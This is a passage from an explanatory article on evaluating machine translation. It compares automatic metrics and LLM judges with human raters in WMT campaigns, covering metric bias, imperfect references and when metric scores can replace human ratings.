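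Lavie and colleagues looked for this effect by recalculating each metric's agreement with raters on a smaller group of systems that had probably not used metrics in training, mostly general-purpose language models and public translation services. On WMT's 0-to-1 scale for system rankings, COMET22's agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed (0.849 to 0.840).

The largest rise, from 0.572 to 0.684, was for a metric that reads only the translation and sees neither source nor reference. Developers have little reason to train systems on it. But it uses the same underlying language model as COMET22 and also learned from WMT ratings, so the trained systems may have exploited errors that this whole family of metrics shares. If so, switching to another metric of the same family would not give a fair comparison. (Removing systems also changes which pairs are left to compare,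 so part of these changes may have other causes.)

### Good translations and imperfect references

In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024), Sweta Agrawal and colleagues found that the metrics of the time were barely sensitive to small differences between translations of the same source, especially when all the translations were good. The metrics also often over- or underestimated the quality of translations in which raters had found no errors.

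Language models have since become better at ranking whole systems, but they still have difficulty identifying flawless translations. In the ESA data studied in October 2026, two human raters reached an F1 of 0.47 at identifying error-free segments, and the four models reached 0.05 to 0.37. On long MQM segments from 2023, neither people nor models got above 0.15. As translation systems improve, more comparisons between them will depend on small errors.

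Many metrics also depend on a human reference, which is no longer reliably better than the translations they score. Kim, Park and Kim (2026) found in *REBEAL* that the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in WMT's MQM campaigns of 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Raters marked errors in 19% to 87% of the reference segments, depending on the language pair.

Kim and colleagues damaged references in seven controlled ways and counted how often a metric gave the same translation a higher score with the damaged reference than with the clean one. The two strongest metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, did this in 8% and 7% of cases on average. When the reference contained a wrong name, such as Pablo Picasso instead of the painter Vicente Siso, the rates were 27% and 23%. In a ranking of nine systems, wrong names changed the order of up to eight of the 36 pairs of systems.

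Wrong names raised the chrF score by 43 points on average. Swapping a name should change a count of shared characters by far less, which raises doubts about how the researchers made these references.

Reference-free judges avoid this problem but can undervalue good human work. In the 2026 campaign, the automatic judge FACET ranked human translations made from scratch far below machine translations that people had corrected. But in the human ratings that Kanojia and colleagues analysed, the translations made from scratch came first.

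### Which decisions a metric can make

Both sides would accept metrics for daily development. A team that tries several changes a day can't pay raters to score each one, and Wei and Jia point out that metrics may be the only source of information when researchers compare very similar systems. Much of a metric's bias should cancel between two versions of one system that share most of their wording. It will not cancel if the change produces the kind of output the metric scores too high, such as more literal translations. WMT data come from competing systems, so they don't show how much of the bias cancels between versions of one system.

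Lavie and colleagues add that developers should not evaluate versions with a metric used in any way to train them. Choosing among many versions by metric score probably exaggerates the winner's lead too, though less than training on the metric does.

Metrics can also narrow a long list of versions before raters score any. The thresholds in the first section are a rough guide. A version that trails by 6.1 points on GPT-4.1's scores would probably also score significantly lower with raters, but a 2-point gap is not a good reason to drop a version. These thresholds come from comparisons between different systems and could be wrong for systems trained on a metric.

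Automatic screening can pass bad systems and reject good ones. The selection for the 2025 campaign let through systems that translated into the wrong dialect or script, and raters caught the problem. But if a metric rejects a good system, raters never see it. WMT planned to have raters score every system in 2026. A team that can't afford this could still have raters check a few translations from each rejected system.

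The two sides differ most over final decisions. Proietti and colleagues consider claims of human parity premature, and Lavie and colleagues say that their thresholds should not replace human evaluation. Wei and Jia would skip raters when a metric is known to be good and its bias can be estimated reliably. A team can estimate the bias from past comparisons in which raters scored many segments. Suppose the metric's score gap between two versions, converted to the raters' scale, typically differs from the raters' gap by 1 point after allowing for rater noise. The metric is then about as accurate as ratings of 225 segments. If the team can have only 100 segments rated, the metric alone is the better guide, as long as the new version was not trained on it. A team that has both ratings and metric scores can combine them with the correction described in the previous section, which removes the metric's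 bias.

When a metric and human raters disagree about two systems of similar quality, the raters are sometimes wrong. In the 2020 WMT campaign, the first human evaluation of two systems contradicted most metrics, but when researchers repeated the human evaluation, the system those metrics preferred won.
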